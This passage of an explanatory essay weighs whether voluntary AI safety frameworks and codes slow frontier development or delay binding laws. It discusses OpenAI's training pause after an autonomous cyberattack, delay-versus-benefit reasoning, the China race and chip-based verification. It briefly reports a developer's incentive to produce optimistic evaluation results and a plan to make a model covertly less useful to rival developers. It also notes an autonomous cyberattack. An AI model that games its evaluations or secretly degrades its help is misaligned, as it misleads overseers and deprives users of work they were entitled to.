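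The threat of law may have influenced the timing of some delays. The day before AI executives were due to meet Trump, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. But Trump had just told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI had little reason to fear federal restrictions. State laws, European regulators and private lawsuits were more credible threats.

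These pressures are strongest after a public incident, and both of OpenAI's training pauses followed one. A developer that cuts corners but has no accident may never face these pressures, so they discourage obvious recklessness much more than they discourage speed.

### Would development have been faster without these instruments?

Even if the present instruments don't make restraint in developers' interest, they might still slow development a little, for example because a test takes a week or because a threshold prompts a discussion that delays work. To measure that effect, researchers would need to know how fast AI would have developed without the instruments, which nobody can observe.

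It is hard to tell whether voluntary instruments have slowed AI development, because there is no good comparison. All the leading American developers have safety frameworks, so they can't be compared with a similar company that lacks one. Comparing the years before and after 2023 doesn't isolate the instruments' effect, because over the same period computing power grew enormously and AI began to speed up research. Progress could therefore be faster in 2026 whether or not the instruments slowed it.

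OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 is the best candidate for a real effect of a voluntary instrument. ABC News reported it on 18 August in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). The same day, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it was concerned about the Hugging Face attack and about early evidence that a model called Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the company's own Preparedness Framework.

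A voluntary code therefore seems to have contributed to a decision to slow down. It is impossible to say how much, because the attack came first and might have been reason enough. Any delay to the release was also short, since OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

Codes can also have unwanted effects. Under Anthropic's old policy, announcing that a model had reached a threshold could have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. GovAI reports that Anthropic itself argued this gave the company an incentive not to make the announcement. A stricter promise might therefore lead to more optimistic test results instead of slower development.

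Comparing how long each developer takes to release a finished model before and after it adopts a framework would give a partial answer. But companies rarely publish when training ended, and with only about a dozen frameworks, one unusual launch could change the result. Without better data, nobody can show either that the instruments made no difference or that they slowed anything by more than a few weeks.

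Voluntary rules may also help bring about binding ones later, as company frameworks did in California, New York and the EU. California's SB 53 took effect a little over two years after Anthropic published the first framework, which is quick for legislation. But the state laws mostly hold companies to their own frameworks, so they do no more than the frameworks to slow companies down. Only the EU went further, because it can take a model off the market.

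### Is slowing down the wrong goal?

Some people would object more to these instruments if they did restrain competition, because if AI is about to cure diseases, people will die as a result of any delay. Amodei takes this concern seriously. He expects that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

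He still wants to slow down, and a simple calculation shows how that can make sense. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits every year for a century, and a disaster would destroy all of them. A one-year delay gives up one year of benefits. It is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about one percentage point, because 1 per cent of 100 years is one year. The assumptions are crude, and people who die during the delay gain nothing from a safer century. But the value of a delay still depends on how much it reduces the risk, and a year in which nobody improves the safeguards gives up the same benefits without making disaster less likely.

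The two sides also mean different speeds by "fast". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz observes that opponents of a slowdown want AI to go fast, but that the progress they imagine is "not all that fast" compared with what supporters of a slowdown fear. Amodei also thinks progress "will still seem fast" after a slowdown. Someone who expects steady improvement will think a slowdown gives up a great deal for little. But a person who expects AI to start building much better AI may want to slow down to a pace that the first person would call fast.

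A second objection is that rivals won't stop. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Trump gave a similar reason in September, when he said critics wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

If Trump is right about the lead, the United States can pause briefly and stay ahead. A country that is eight months ahead can pause for three and still be five months ahead, provided its rival doesn't speed up. The objection is stronger if the lead is small, or if China can steal or copy American models during the pause. Even then, it is a reason to seek an agreement that includes China and that both sides can check. It doesn't show that such an agreement is impossible. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check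 limits on large training runs by monitoring the chips that developers use, though both governments would have to accept inspections.

Stratechery's larger concern is who would be in control. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to make the model secretly less useful to people building frontier language models, on the grounds that it didn't want to speed up less careful developers. It soon backed down and agreed to tell users when it was handing their requests to a weaker model. A safety measure that holds back only a company's rivals also protects its lead. Mowshowitz accepts that any deliberate slowdown gives some group the power to choose a path for everyone, and he finds this worrying. But he thinks leaving the choice to the race is riskier, so he wants to work out the best way of making it. Limits that apply equally to the leader would address at least part of the concern about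 control.

### Do voluntary codes delay laws?

Karpf raises the opposite objection, that the industry shouldn't be allowed to police itself at all. A voluntary code can make a law seem unnecessary. Legislators can tell voters that companies are dealing with the problem, and companies can ask for time to show that their code works.

Europe nearly adopted voluntary codes instead of binding rules for the most general AI models. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for developers of these models, with no penalties at first, while the European Parliament wanted binding rules. In the United States, the vice-president presented the 2026 White House accord as an alternative to regulation.

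But the European proposal failed, and the duties in the final Act are binding. California and New York also passed laws after companies had published frameworks, and legislators could copy requirements that the companies had already shown they could meet. The US Congress might have passed nothing even without codes, so this objection also lacks a comparison to support it.

Companies' responses to specific bills are more revealing than their general support for regulation. In August 2024, three months after promising in Seoul to publish a framework, OpenAI opposed the California bill that Newsom later vetoed, arguing that the federal government should set the rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, and Amodei has since published a legislative proposal for testing frontier models. GovAI's reviewers still thought in early 2026 that Anthropic was doing less to promote regulation than its own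 reasoning required. They argued that if no company can safely slow down alone, Anthropic should be pressing much harder for rules that bind them all.

Voluntary codes are most likely to delay a law when they have no end date. A code that expired after two years would force legislators to decide whether to replace it, and by then they would have evidence about which companies had kept their promises.
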